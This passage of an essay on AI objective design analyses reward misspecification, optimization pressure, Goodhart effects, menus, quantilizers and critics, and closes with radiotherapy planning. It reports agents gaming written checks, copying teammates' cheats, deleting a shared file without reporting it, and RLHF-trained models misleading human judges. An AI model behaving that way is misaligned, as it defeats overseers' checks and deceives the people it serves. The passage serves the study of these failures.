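| The two objectives | 65% | 3.19 |
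| Also the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Also the coefficient and a chart of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Without the coefficient, more than half of the participants did no better than chance, and when shown it, they could do well by picking the objective with the higher coefficient. The "expert" ranking came from the task's true score, so it contained no human errors. It also contained no lotteries, and participants didn't rank anything themselves. The study shows that people struggle to predict behavior from a formula, even one with four numbers, but it doesn't show that the method would have caught the errors in the driving papers.

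A follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), came closer to real design work by asking another 11 practitioners to set eight weights in the objective for a simulated moon lander. For each of 15 pairs of landings, all of them saw which one an expert preferred and how their current weights scored both. Six also saw the coefficient after every change. The landers trained with those six people's objectives reached the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other five.

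The difference was just statistically significant (*p* = 0.042), but the groups were so small that the true difference could easily be much larger or smaller. The control group's average and standard error, both 0.20, are what we would expect if one person's objective almost always worked and the other four almost never did. The coefficient also saved people little work. Those who saw it adjusted their weights an average of 44 times, and the others 50 times.

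Muslimani and colleagues therefore also let software set the weights. The software maximizes a smooth version of the coefficient, the average of

*y* tanh(*α*(*G*₁ − *G*₂)),

where *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the objective's scores for two trajectories, *y* is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if she prefers the second, and *α* sets how sharply the formula responds to differences. Because tanh levels off, a few answers that contradict the rest have little influence. With 148 of the expert's preferences, the resulting landers reached the pad 70 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than the 50 percent achieved by the usual learning method. The lander's standard reward function reached it every time. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the new method did produce clearly different driving styles from preferences for fast, aggressive or timid driving.

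### Reading an objective as evidence

The methods above try to improve what the author writes. An AI could instead assume that the author has made mistakes. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written objective as evidence about what its author wants in the situations she had in mind. If she wants *w*, they assume that the probability of her writing the objective *v* is

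*P*(*v* | *w*) ∝ exp(*β* *U*(*v*, *w*)),

where *U*(*v*, *w*) measures how good, by the standard *w*, the behavior produced by *v* would be in those situations, and *β* measures how skilled she is at writing objectives. The AI then uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each possible *w* is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot whose designer thought about grass and dirt but forgot that the robot might meet lava. Her test maps contained no lava, so any score for lava would have produced the same behavior there, and the maps gave the robot no information about which score was right. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to every score from −10 to 10, and a shortcut across one square of lava would save it 4 points. If it maximizes its average score, it takes the shortcut, because lava averages 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it plan for the worst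 plausible score, so it goes around. In their simulations, far fewer robots went into lava with this method, although it worked less well when the robot first had to sort unfamiliar terrain into familiar categories.

The same reasoning might help with crash penalties. If careful driving avoided every crash in the test scenarios, penalties of 50 and 500,000 would have led to the same driving there. A car using this method would treat both penalties as possible and plan for the larger one.

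One drawback of the method is excessive caution. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold. The method also works only if the AI's list of possible objectives includes something close to the right one. And it assumes that authors make random errors, whereas most participants in Booth and colleagues' experiment made the same one. An AI given information about the errors people usually make could correct for them, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name such errors as a subject for future work.

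They also expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. Asking fits naturally into an assistance game, a broader idea that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this game, a person and an AI both try to maximize the person's reward, but only she knows what it is, so the AI has to learn from what she does and says. Suppose the AI estimates a 90 percent chance that she would value a plan at 10 and a 10 percent chance that she would value it at −50. If it goes ahead, the average value is 4. If it asks first and she stops the plan when she dislikes it, the average is 9. Asking is therefore better unless it takes up time that she values at more than 5.

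This gives an AI a reason to defer to people without anyone having to write a correct objective. But the benefit depends on the person deciding being able to recognize a bad plan. When the AI shows her what a plan would do and lets her decide, she faces the same difficulties as someone choosing between predicted outcome distributions.

### From a description to an objective

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) starts earlier, with an ordinary description of the task. The objective's author lists her aims and asks why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" turns out to serve "minimize time," so only the second stays on the list, which guards against rewarding means as ends. She then finds something measurable for each remaining aim, such as trip time in seconds. An algorithm uses a map of causes and effects to choose the least demanding set of measurements that covers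 every aim on the list.

Finally, she answers questions about invented pairs of trips, and software works out the weights. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining possibilities, so 20 answers can shrink them about a millionfold. The author never has to say how many points a crash is worth, but she does have to say whether she would accept, for example, a slightly higher chance of a crash for a faster trip. (That example supposes that the software describes lotteries. Shi and Knox describe questions about single trips.)

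The procedure has her answer each question only once and treats every answer as final. The weights are therefore always consistent with her answers, but one careless answer can exclude the right weights. As with menus, repeating some questions in different words would reveal such mistakes.

Knox and colleagues had earlier suggested expressing every outcome in money instead of choosing weights. The US government values a statistical life at $11.6 million, so trips worth $20 each to their passengers justify at most one death per 580,000 trips. This standard is far stricter than any in the audit, and whoever writes the objective doesn't have to invent the value of a life. The method gives less guidance on outcomes that no agency has priced, such as frightening a passenger.

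### When a language model reads the objective

A language model can infer many things that an author forgets to write. If she asks it to plan a fast delivery route, she doesn't need to add an instruction about pedestrians. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people understand language. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all are, because the speaker would otherwise have said so. Missing outcomes should therefore cause less trouble in a prose objective than in a formula, provided that the model's inferences affect what the AI finally does.

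*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares systems in which a language model turns a short task description into reward code. Software uses the code to train a simulated robot, and the model revises the code after seeing the results, so the model does the trial and error instead of a person. According to the paper, such rewards typically far outperform human-written ones. Two of the researchers watched videos of the robots and rated whether each had completed its task and whether it had done so in the way they expected.

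No system consistently managed both on the harder tasks. In one task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well while pressing on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. Nine of 67 policies for a humanoid robot earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's reference score, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Human ratings of completion correlated well with the benchmark's score for simple arm movements (0.78) but poorly for assisting patients (0.36) and for the humanoid (0.26).

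The benchmark's hand-written reference was partly to blame because it stated the task poorly. The researchers showed that a robot could earn a similar score for walking or crawling by hopping backward or rocking in place. The descriptions also contributed, since they usually state what the robot should achieve but leave out much of how it should do so. A longer description might not have solved the problem, because the raters agreed less about whether behavior was natural (0.54) than about whether the robot had completed the task (0.83). These figures are rough because there were only two raters, but an obvious failure such as a crushed arm can be recognized without a large sample.

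In these systems, the model reads the description while it writes the code, and the robot then learns from the code alone. An AI that reads the description before each decision can use its general knowledge every time, so it might well avoid the crushed arm. It would still have to decide how much risk to accept under an instruction such as "drive quickly but safely."

The author can test how far her written objective departs from what she wants. She could give the model her text and ask it to choose between leaving a car parked and taking a trip with a one in six chance of a crash, then one in a thousand, then one in 100,000. The crash probability at which it starts to choose the trip is its indifference point under her instructions. She could also rank a set of lotteries herself and use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to compare her ranking with the model's. She should vary the wording,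 since framing can affect language models too, and check that the model's actions match its answers.

She would also have to repeat the test whenever she changed models. People who write objectives in prose often work by trial and error too, rewriting an instruction until one model responds as they hoped. If prose behaves like the reward functions in Booth and colleagues' experiments, an instruction tuned to one model may work much worse with the next.

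## How much optimization pressure falls on human error in each design

Even a well-tested objective contains some errors, and so does the judgment of anyone choosing from a menu of predicted outcomes. The damage these errors do depends on how hard the selection process searches. A driving objective whose crash penalty is too low may do no harm when an AI uses it to choose among three sensible routes. But if the AI uses it to search every possible way of moving the car, it will probably find a maneuver that scores well only because the penalty is too low.

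### Measuring the pressure

Suppose a person or a program scores *n* options and takes the one with the highest score. To see how strongly this favors high scores, we can compare it with taking an option at random. Let *u* be the share of all possible options that score lower than a given one. A random pick is equally likely to have any *u* between 0 and 1. The best of *n* lies below *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability *u*ⁿ, so its density at *u* is *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, averages the logarithm of the ratio between them:

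∫₀¹ *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ ln(*nu*ⁿ⁻¹) d*u* = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Picking the best of 8 options comes to 1.2 nats, and picking the best of a million comes to 12.8. Once the number of options is large, doubling it adds about 0.7 nats.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. It is nearly exact when the same option is unlikely to come up twice. But if the options come in two equally common kinds, one better than the other, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples are drawn. Choosing among a million candidates that are all versions of three plans therefore applies far less pressure than the 12.8 nats the formula gives.

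### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose the measured value of each option is its true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Measured values then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of eight draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.42, so the highest measured value among eight options averages 1.42 × √2, or about 2.0. True value and error contribute equally to the spread, so the top option's true value and error each average 1.0. With a million options, the highest draw averages 4.86, and the top option's true value and error each average 3.4.

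James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The measure isn't biased for any single option, but the option that scores highest probably had a favorable error, so on average it turns out worse than its score. In this example, halving every score would correct the overestimate on average without changing which option scores highest.

The curse alone is no reason to search less. The option with the highest estimate out of a million falls short of that estimate by more than the top option out of eight does, but its true value is still more than three times as high.

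### When a stronger search gives a worse result

Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The measure in the last example still works fairly well as a target, but two changes to the error would ruin it.

Errors can have a heavy tail, which means that very large errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*² for every *x* above 1. Among eight options, the largest error is typically 3 or 4, so true value still affects which option wins. Among a million, the largest error is typically more than 1,000. True values hardly ever fall outside the range from −5 to 5, so they have almost no influence on which option wins, and the winner's true value is close to that of an option picked at random.

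The other is a hidden harm that grows with the measured benefit. A plan with higher predicted profit, for example, may also carry more risk that the measure leaves out. Suppose measured values follow a standard normal distribution and the hidden harm is 0.2 times the square of the measured value. A little selection for measured value then helps, but a lot leads to plans whose hidden harm is as large as their measured benefit.

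| Options compared | Pressure (nats) | True value of winner, normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors | Hidden costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.4 | 0.003 | 0.1 |

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of the two middle cases. It considers options that score above a threshold as that threshold rises. If the error is independent of true value and has a light enough tail, the average true value of these options grows without limit. If the error has a heavy tail and true value has a lighter one, the average falls back to the average for all options. An AI that accepts any plan above a very high score is therefore no safer than one that looks for the maximum.

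Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, which are programs trained to predict how people would rate a text. The scores looked roughly normally distributed in most of the tests, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the models' errors have light tails too. But the researchers think the errors are probably not independent of true value, so a case like the one in the last column remains possible. They also didn't test people, whose errors may have heavy tails. A reader who overlooks a 1 percent chance of a loss misjudges the option by a hundredth of that loss, and losses from wars, epidemics and financial crises have heavy tails.

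### A fixed objective and a growing search

As an AI becomes more capable, the errors in its written objective stay the same, but the optimization pressure on them grows. An AI that compares a million plans puts 12.8 nats of pressure on those errors, and one that compares a billion puts 19.7. The objective's author may never notice the increase, because the text hasn't changed.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, even though simple or random behavior would be safe. Limiting the AI's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. Similarly, when options have hidden harms, the highest-scoring of 100 can be better than the highest-scoring of 8 or of a million. But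 the right limit on capability depends on how wrong the objective is, and the person who wrote it usually doesn't know that.

The person who writes the objective can revise it when she sees bad results. But the AI then optimizes each revision just as strongly, and people may not be able to revise anything after a disaster. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that repeatedly retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows the decline in quality, but by less each time.

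The third design, in which people judge only the outcome that occurs, doesn't weaken the search either. An adviser rewarded according to a person's rating has a strong incentive to search a million plans for the one whose outcome the person will rate highest. The design therefore helps only if Oesterheld is right that people judge outcomes better than distributions.

### Who fills the menu

Suppose a computer draws eight options at random from a million candidates, and a person reads the forecasts and picks one. Her errors are subject to 1.2 nats of optimization pressure, however capable the predictor is. She pushes toward whatever appeals to her, but so weakly that Hudson was nearly right to argue that people who compare forecasts aren't pushing in any particular direction.

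Now suppose that the AI predicts how much she would like each of the million candidates and shows her the top eight. Her favorite among those eight is the option she would have picked from the whole million, so the pressure on her errors is 12.8 nats. Nearly all of it comes from how the AI filled the menu, since picking one of the eight at random would still apply about 11.4 nats. Oesterheld worried about this situation, in which the AI gains by finding actions whose distributions look good. Hudson's method of halving a million actions 20 times also leads to her favorite among the million, so it applies the same 12.8 nats. Both designs apply this pressure even when every forecast is honest.

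Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is a trap, which looks better than any good option but would be a disaster. A random menu of eight contains a trap about once in 1,250 decisions. The million candidates contain about 100 traps, so a menu of the eight most appealing will almost certainly consist entirely of traps, and the person choosing will see no sign of a problem in the forecasts.

The AI can also choose the menu using a measure that doesn't share her errors. Suppose it estimates each candidate's true value with a standard normal error independent of hers, and shows her the eight candidates with the highest estimates. The table compares the results when her errors are also normal.

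| How the eight places are filled | True value of her choice | Her error about it |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| By a perfect prediction of her judgment | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| By a rough prediction of her judgment (correlation 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| By a separate estimate of true value | 3.8 | 1.2 |

With the separate estimate, her choice is better than if she had read all million forecasts herself, and her own errors come under little more pressure than with a random menu. The pressure falls instead on the AI's estimate, whose error for the chosen option averages 2.6. If that error had a heavy tail, the shortlist would be no better than a random one, but she would still gain about 1.0 by choosing among the eight options, and she could reject them all.

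A short menu is weak evidence of safety unless we know who chose its options and by what measure. The design in the last row is hard to achieve because an AI needs some standard to estimate how good an option is. If that standard is a written objective, the design has the objective's errors, though a person now checks the top-scoring options. If the AI learned its standard from human ratings, its errors will tend to resemble the reader's, and the design becomes one of the two in the rows above.

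### Overoptimization of learned objectives

In 2022 the researchers Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how search strength affects results in language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so a large reward model, which they called the gold model, took the place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, selected answers by the proxies' scores and checked what the gold model thought of the selected answers. Its score first rose and then fell while the proxies' scores kept rising, which they called overoptimization. For picking the best of *n* answers, they fitted the curve

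gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* is the square root of the pressure in nats, and *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to zero at twice that distance, so a search with four times the best number of nats loses everything it had gained. The hidden costs above produce nearly the same shape, because the measured value of a winner grows roughly with the square root of the pressure.

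Later work has partly clarified what makes the decline worse. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarizes findings that larger proxies led to higher gold scores, while the size of the model being selected from made little difference, although Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. In other experiments, more capable agents often earned higher measured rewards and lower true ones. These results could both hold if more capable AIs apply more nats of optimization without doing more damage per nat.

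The amount of human feedback also limits how much pressure an objective can bear. Gao and colleagues varied it but found no clean formula, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, true values are normal with standard deviation *σ*, people compare *M* pairs of answers, and a fraction *p* of all answers is relevant to any given question. The average gain in true value from *K* nats of selection is then at most

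*σ* √(2 min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*))).

The first part of the limit holds for any method of selection. At 12.8 nats, it allows a gain of 5.1 standard deviations, and picking the best of a million answers by a perfect measure achieves 4.9. The second part arises because, as far as anyone can tell, answers that nobody compared are average. The best an AI can do is therefore to find the best answer among those that people compared.

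In their largest dataset, a gold model with 70 billion parameters made 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 questions. If comparisons for one question provide no information about the others, *pM* is 300 and the limit is 6.4 nats, which is the pressure from picking the best of about 1,600 answers. Searching harder than that can't increase the gain and risks a loss. To justify picking the best of a million answers, the designers would need about 184,000 comparisons per question, roughly 600 times as many. In general, doubling the limit requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

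Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the gains, including when the preferences were noisy. The gold model stood in for people, as it had in 2022, and its preferences counted as the truth. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how optimization pressure acts on the errors of a learned measure, but weaker evidence about the errors people themselves make.

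### Agents that game written checks

Recent AI agents still exploit the gap between a written check and what its author wanted. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example from Faisal, someone asked an agent to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The instruction measured success only by free space and didn't account for the other team.

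Some of the strongest available models cheated least, which we wouldn't expect if optimization pressure were all that mattered. How a developer trains a model clearly matters a great deal. The figures are rough. Claude Opus 5.5's rate is estimated at 4.1 percent but could be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The figures also count only the cheating that the testers recognized. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats its own figures for cheating as lower limits for this reason. The Decoder reports that the institute warns that more capable models might cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more harm, even if they cheat no more often.

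Adding prohibitions to an objective can reduce cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models security exercises with and without written rules against cheating. The strictest rules reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Some of the remaining cheating had shifted to a different method, and four models cheated more under some of the rules than without them. When an author prohibits each loophole she finds, the AI's search shifts toward the ones she missed.

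Agents that work together can also combine their searches. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, which were told that work would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. A third cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. One agent's discovery can therefore expose an objective to something like the pressure of the whole group's search, even if each agent looks at only a few options.

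### Training on human approval

There is less evidence about errors in human judgment. In the best-known study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using rewards designed to resemble human approval. They gave people three minutes to judge each answer or ten for each program, and paid them more for judging correctly.

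| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Judgments that were wrong, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general human preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training hardly increased how often the answers and programs were correct, but it made people more likely to accept wrong ones. The increase was 24.1 percentage points for the questions with ratings of similar answers and 18.3 for the programs. The trained model defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and its programs became harder to read while passing the simple tests that people tend to write.

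These results are now weak evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They still consider it clear from theory and from experience with commercial systems that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

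The study of shopping chatbots by Liang and colleagues is now better evidence that training on people's approval can leave those people worse off. Gao and colleagues measured how many nats of optimization against a reward model it takes before true quality starts to fall, but nobody has measured this for human judges.

Researchers could test this by asking participants to choose from menus of options whose true values the researchers know. They could fill some menus at random and others with the most appealing options from a pool of 100, 10,000 or a million candidates. If the true value of people's choices kept rising as the pool grew, the problem Oesterheld worries about would be mild in practice. If it started to fall, the pool size at which that happened would show how large a pool an AI can safely draw from.

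### Random draws from a trusted set

The simplest way to limit the pressure is to start with options that people already have reason to trust, such as plans written by human experts, and select only weakly among them. In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed a rule of this kind called the quantilizer, which ranks the trusted options by a written objective and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, such as the top 2 percent.

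The rule makes any option at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the trusted set, and we don't need to know the objective's errors to guarantee this. With *q* at 2 percent, a disaster that occurs in one trusted plan in 10,000 can occur in at most one selected plan in 200, even if the objective favors disasters as strongly as possible.

A menu of *n* options drawn at random from the trusted set has the same limit, with *n* in place of 1/*q*, because a person can't choose a disastrous option more often than one appears on her menu. The bounds in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) include this limit as an extreme case. If the regulator from an earlier section accepts a 0.5 percent chance of disaster, and one trusted option in 10,000 is disastrous, she can read up to 50 options. With normal errors, her choice then has an average true value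 of 1.6. If she combines the methods, the factors multiply, so when a quantilizer fills eight places on her menu from the top 2 percent, the risk can reach 8 × 50 = 400 times the original, or 4 percent.

Limiting the number of nats, as developers often do when training language models, is a weaker protection. Suppose an AI behaves normally 99 percent of the time and, the other 1 percent of the time, takes an action that used to have a probability of one in a million. This change is only about 0.08 nats, but it makes the action 10,000 times as likely. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, an AI can reach any measured reward in this way while staying as close to its original behavior as its designers require.

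Random draws lose the value of the options that nobody finds. With normal errors, the best of 50 options is worth less than half as much as the best of a million. For a new problem, the trusted set may contain nothing good. The trust may also be misplaced, because plans that were harmless when people carried them out slowly may do harm when an AI carries them out quickly, and a one in 10,000 chance is difficult to verify from past experience.

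### Keeping the menu small

A short menu is easier to read, and with random draws it gives up fairly little. With normal errors, doubling the menu from eight options to 16 raises the average yield only from 1.0 to 1.25.

This works only if the person stops after one menu. If she rejects nine menus of eight options and picks from the tenth, she has chosen from 80 options, and the pressure has risen from 1.2 to 3.4 nats. An AI that learns from her rejections to predict what she will like raises it further. The limit therefore has to cover all the options she sees for one decision. She could still reject every option and do nothing, and a good menu would list doing nothing as an option.

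### Proposers that gain nothing from being chosen

An AI system that earns a reward whenever a person takes one of its suggestions has an incentive to predict her taste. Developers can remove that reward. Using two competing predictors and scoring their forecasts only for accuracy only partly removes it, because somebody or something still has to propose the options.

Without a reward, nothing pushes a proposer to find good options. Developers could reward it for the outcome, as Oesterheld suggests for advisers, which would move the optimization pressure onto errors in judging outcomes. They could also reward it according to a separate estimate of value, as in the last row of the earlier table, which would move the pressure onto errors in that estimate. Either approach may be an improvement if those errors are smaller or have lighter tails, but the proposer would still be optimizing against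 them.

Developers can also reintroduce selection for appeal. If a company tries 1,000 versions of its menu software and keeps the one whose suggestions customers accept most often, it applies 5.9 nats of selection for acceptance, even though no version was rewarded for being chosen. The harm depends on how much the versions differ in their ability to exploit customers' mistakes. The company can avoid this selection by comparing versions on the outcomes of their suggestions, which takes longer and costs more.

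### A second AI that criticizes the options

A second AI could look for flaws in each option and report them before the person chooses. If the options are drawn at random, this reduces an already small risk. If one candidate in 10,000 is a trap and the second AI exposes 99 percent of traps, the chance that eight random options include an undetected trap is about 8 in a million.

The same critic gives much less protection when the AI fills the menu with the most appealing of a million candidates. The critic has to catch all of the roughly 100 traps among them, because any trap it misses goes to the top of the menu. If its mistakes are independent, it catches every trap only 37 percent of the time. To do so 95 percent of the time, it could miss only about one trap in 2,000. A critic therefore works better as an addition to weak selection than as a replacement for it.

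The critic may make the same mistakes as the AI that fills the menu. Two copies of one model probably overlook many of the same flaws. If the AI that fills the menu can test its candidates on the critic first, or if training rewards it for getting past the critic, the critic becomes part of the measure being optimized, and the search favors options with flaws that neither the critic nor the person notices. The person also has to judge the criticism, and a convincing objection to a good option can mislead her as easily as an attractive forecast for a bad one.

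Agents may propose a bad option again after it has been rejected. In Vaid's experiments, 34 percent of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. To prevent this, a menu system in which many agents propose options would have to hide rejected proposals from the other agents, which would also keep them from learning what was wrong with those proposals.

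## Radiotherapy planning, where both designs are in use

Radiotherapy treats cancer by aiming beams of radiation at a tumor. The beams also pass through healthy tissue, so every plan trades the dose to the tumor against the damage to nearby organs. A planner can write that trade-off into an objective for software to optimize, or the software can compute many plans for a person to choose from. Hospitals use both methods, and researchers have compared them on the same patients, a comparison that is rare in other fields.

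### Weights, ranked goals and sliders

Craft (2013), in *Multi-criteria optimization methods in radiation therapy planning*, describes the calculation behind both methods. The software divides the patient's scan into about a million small cubes and the beams into about 10,000 narrow beamlets. If *x* lists the strengths of the beamlets and *d* the doses in the cubes, then

*d* = *Dx*,

where the matrix *D* gives the dose that each beamlet delivers to each cube. The software looks for the *x* that minimizes a written objective *f*(*d*) within fixed limits, such as a maximum dose to the spinal cord.

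In the usual method, *f* adds up weighted penalties, such as those for underdosing the tumor and for irradiating a salivary gland. The physician states what she wants. A planner sets the weights, runs the optimizer, looks at the plan and adjusts the weights. The two keep revising the plan until the physician is satisfied or they run out of time. The designers of driving objectives also worked by trial and error, but radiotherapy planners repeat the process for each patient, and a physician sees the actual plan before treatment.

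Some physicians rank their goals instead. In an example based on Craft's, the software first maximizes the chance of controlling the tumor while keeping the spinal cord below 45 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose). If the best achievable chance is 98 percent, the software then minimizes the lung dose while keeping the chance at 97 percent or more. Without that one-point allowance, it would reject any plan that lowered the chance even slightly, however much lung damage the plan prevented.

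In multicriteria optimization, the software computes a set of Pareto-optimal plans before anyone chooses a trade-off. *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017) explains that *n* objectives require at least *n* + 1 plans, and that the software it describes computes about 4*n*. Each objective has a slider. When the physician moves one to reduce the dose to the rectum, the software blends the stored plans and immediately shows how the doses to the tumor and the other organs change. Once she is satisfied, the software converts the blend into settings for the treatment machine. This conversion can change the doses slightly.

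Blending works because doses add up. Delivering two plans together, each at half strength, gives every cube the average of their doses. The blend is a single plan with a known result, whereas mixing options in the earlier example of speed and safety meant gambling between them. Weighted sums therefore miss fewer good options here. Blending can still fail when a rule limits the share of an organ that may receive a given dose. Suppose each of two plans gives 60 Gy to a different fifth of an organ and nothing to the rest. Both meet a rule that at most 20 percent of the organ may receive 30 Gy or more. Their average breaks it, because 40 percent of the organ then receives 30 Gy.

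### The dose-volume histogram

While moving the sliders, the physician watches a dose-volume histogram, a chart with a curve for the tumor and one for each organ. The height of a curve at dose *t* is the share of the tumor or organ that receives at least *t*. Every curve starts at 100 percent and falls, and the area under it is the average dose. She wants the tumor's curve to stay near 100 percent up to the prescribed dose and the curves for healthy organs to drop early. The chart doesn't show where in an organ the high doses fall, so she also looks at maps of the dose.

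A dose-volume histogram describes how dose is spread over tissue, not over possible futures, although a lottery's probabilities can produce the same kind of curve. Suppose half of a salivary gland receives 40 Gy and the other half receives nothing. The patient may still get saliva from the spared half. In a lottery with the same curve, half of all patients would receive 40 Gy throughout the gland and the others would receive none. So a physician who reads histograms well may still be bad at comparing lotteries.

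Planners handle much of the uncertainty with a written rule before they compute any plan. Patients don't lie in exactly the same position every day, so planners also irradiate a margin around the target. In the study by Müller and colleagues, the margin was 3 millimeters for brain tumors and 8 for most prostate cancers.

Patients ultimately care about cures and complications, not doses. Some models convert doses into chances of a cure or a complication, but Craft reports that planners rarely use these models to design plans because too little clinical data supports them. The physician therefore sees predicted doses and has to judge what they mean for the patient. Craft adds that the choice between a higher chance of a cure and a lower chance of complications depends on the patient's preferences, but in the studies below, physicians and planners made the choices.

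The dose forecasts are very reliable. In *A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiotherapy Planning for Patients* (Tsang, Tsui and colleagues, 2024), staff delivered each selected plan to a test object with detectors before treating the patient, and all the selected machine-made plans passed. A physicist could test a rejected plan in the same way, so its forecast can be checked too. The software also is not rewarded when a physician picks a particular plan.

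Radiotherapy is an unusually favorable setting for menus. The readers are experts, the forecasts are accurate, and the physicians in Müller and colleagues' study had only about nine sliders for a prostate plan and 15 for a brain plan. If menus failed here, they would probably fail in harder settings too, but success here is only weak evidence that they would work when filled by an AI that gains from being chosen.

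The companies that make the software have a stake in the results. RaySearch's *MULTI-CRITERIA OPTIMIZATION IN RAYSTATION* describes the slider system used in most of these studies. The company developed the system with Massachusetts General Hospital, where Craft and Müller's team worked.

### Sliders compared with trial and error

In *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners to efficiently produce high quality treatment* (Kierkels, Visser and colleagues, 2015), three novices used sliders to plan treatments for 20 patients with head and neck cancer, for whom experienced planners had already made conventional plans. Two oncologists, who didn't know which plans were which, rated the general quality of the novices' plans 3.6 out of 5 on average and the experts' plans 3.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the oncologists compared the plans side by side,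 they preferred the conventional plan for 60 percent of the patients, which could also be due to chance with so few patients. The novices took about 43 minutes per plan, and the experts about 205 minutes of hands-on work.

The novices' plans also reduced the average dose to the parotid gland on the side away from the tumor from 28.1 to 23.0 Gy. According to a model based on that gland, this lowers the risk of severe dry mouth from 27 to 19 percent. Yet the oncologists rated the parotid doses about the same in both sets of plans (4.3 for the novices and 4.4 for the experts). They may have considered both doses low enough, or not noticed how much the difference mattered. They might have rated the doses differently if they had been shown the estimated risks.

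Other comparisons also found that sliders save time, including work by Craft and others on brain and pancreatic tumors, which Kierkels and colleagues cite. In *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy*, a study of stomach cancer, active planning took a median of 37 minutes with multicriteria optimization and 91 minutes without it, though the dose to the tumor was slightly less even. In *Maximizing dosimetric benefits of IMRT in the treatment of localized prostate cancer*, two physicians who didn't know how the plans had been made preferred the multicriteria plan to the approved one in all nine cases.

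The evidence on quality is harder to interpret. Kierkels and colleagues and the nine-case prostate study both used a different company's software for the conventional plans, so some of the differences may come from the optimizers. In the Kierkels study, the novices also chose the final plans without a physician, using a list of clinical criteria and colored markers that showed which criteria a plan met. That study therefore shows that a menu can help an inexperienced person make a good plan, but it doesn't test whether a menu captures a physician's preferences better.

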